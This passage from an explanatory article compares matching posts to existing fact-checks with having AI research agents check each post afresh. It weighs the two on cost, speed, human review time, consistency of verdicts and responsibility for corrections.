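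An agent that finds such an article still has to decide whether it applies. If someone posts that lemon water "eases" the flu, a careless agent could copy the verdict from the fact-check of A, as a careless matching system would. A careful agent could read the whole article, see that it only addresses whether lemon water cures the flu, and look for evidence on symptoms.

Fresh checking therefore does not remove the need for an archive, and fact-checkers are adding to it under worsening conditions. The closures that Ryan recorded in 2025 include Logically Facts in Ireland, which stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

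### Cost and speed

*Fathom*, an automated research system from the University of New Brunswick, checks a claim in under 22 seconds on average. At that speed, about 255 copies running day and night could check a million posts a day, which a large platform could easily manage. But Fathom was unreliable, scoring 0.20 out of 1 on the final test of a 2025 competition that assessed both the evidence and the verdict.

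The models don't have to be large. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system, unrelated to Newtral's tool of the same name, that uses live web searches and a model with only 4 billion parameters. It was right on 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse.

The price of a fresh check depends mainly on searches and model use, which *OpenFactCheck* recorded separately for each system it tested. Suppose a search costs half a cent. RealTiCheck's five questions would then cost 2.5 cents per claim, before the cost of running the model. At that rate, checking a thousand rewordings of A would cost $25, and checking a million posts a day would cost $25,000 a day. Trying to match each post first would hardly reduce the daily cost if, as in the earlier example, only 1,000 of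 the million posts repeat a checked claim. Filtering out posts that make no checkable claim would save far more.

People's time is a bigger expense. If Caulfield spent five minutes validating each of his agent's 82 checks, he would need almost seven hours. At that rate, validating a thousand fresh checks of reworded versions of A would take 83 hours. Confirming a thousand matches at 30 seconds each would take just over eight hours, because the reviewer only has to compare two claims instead of following a new chain of evidence. Both review times are assumptions, and nobody appears to have timed people doing the two tasks on the same posts or published the full cost per post of both methods.

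### Consistency and responsibility for the verdict

Matching gives every recognised version of a claim the same verdict, while separate checks may give different ones. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of judging each of ten rewordings of A correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time, and two neighbours who received different versions could see opposite verdicts. In practice the errors would probably cluster, because the searches would find many of the same pages. If the original fact-check is wrong, however, matching puts the same wrong label on every matched post.

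Human fact-checkers can be very consistent when they have enough evidence. After adjusting for minor differences in ratings, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* found only one conflicting verdict among the 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The fact-checkers in the RealTiCheck study initially disagreed on 27% of their claims, but those claims were less than a day old and evidence was limited, so an automated system would probably also be less consistent on breaking news than on old rumours. No published study seems to have given a system that checks each post afresh many ordinary rewordings of the same claim and counted how often its verdict changed.

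A fact-checker who corrects one article can correct the label on every post matched to it, but when automated checks assess each post separately, there is no shared article to correct. Caulfield's agent at least links to its sources, and DiResta takes responsibility for her bot's notes by approving them. Full Fact is experimenting with generative AI to search videos for health claims worth checking, but it never asks its models whether a claim is true.

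The most useful comparison would test a matching system and a research agent on the same reworded posts, then retest the agent with all fact-checking sites blocked. The difference between the agent's two scores would show how much it relies on earlier fact-checks. No one has yet given a figure for this reliance, and the closest is Caulfield's "many".
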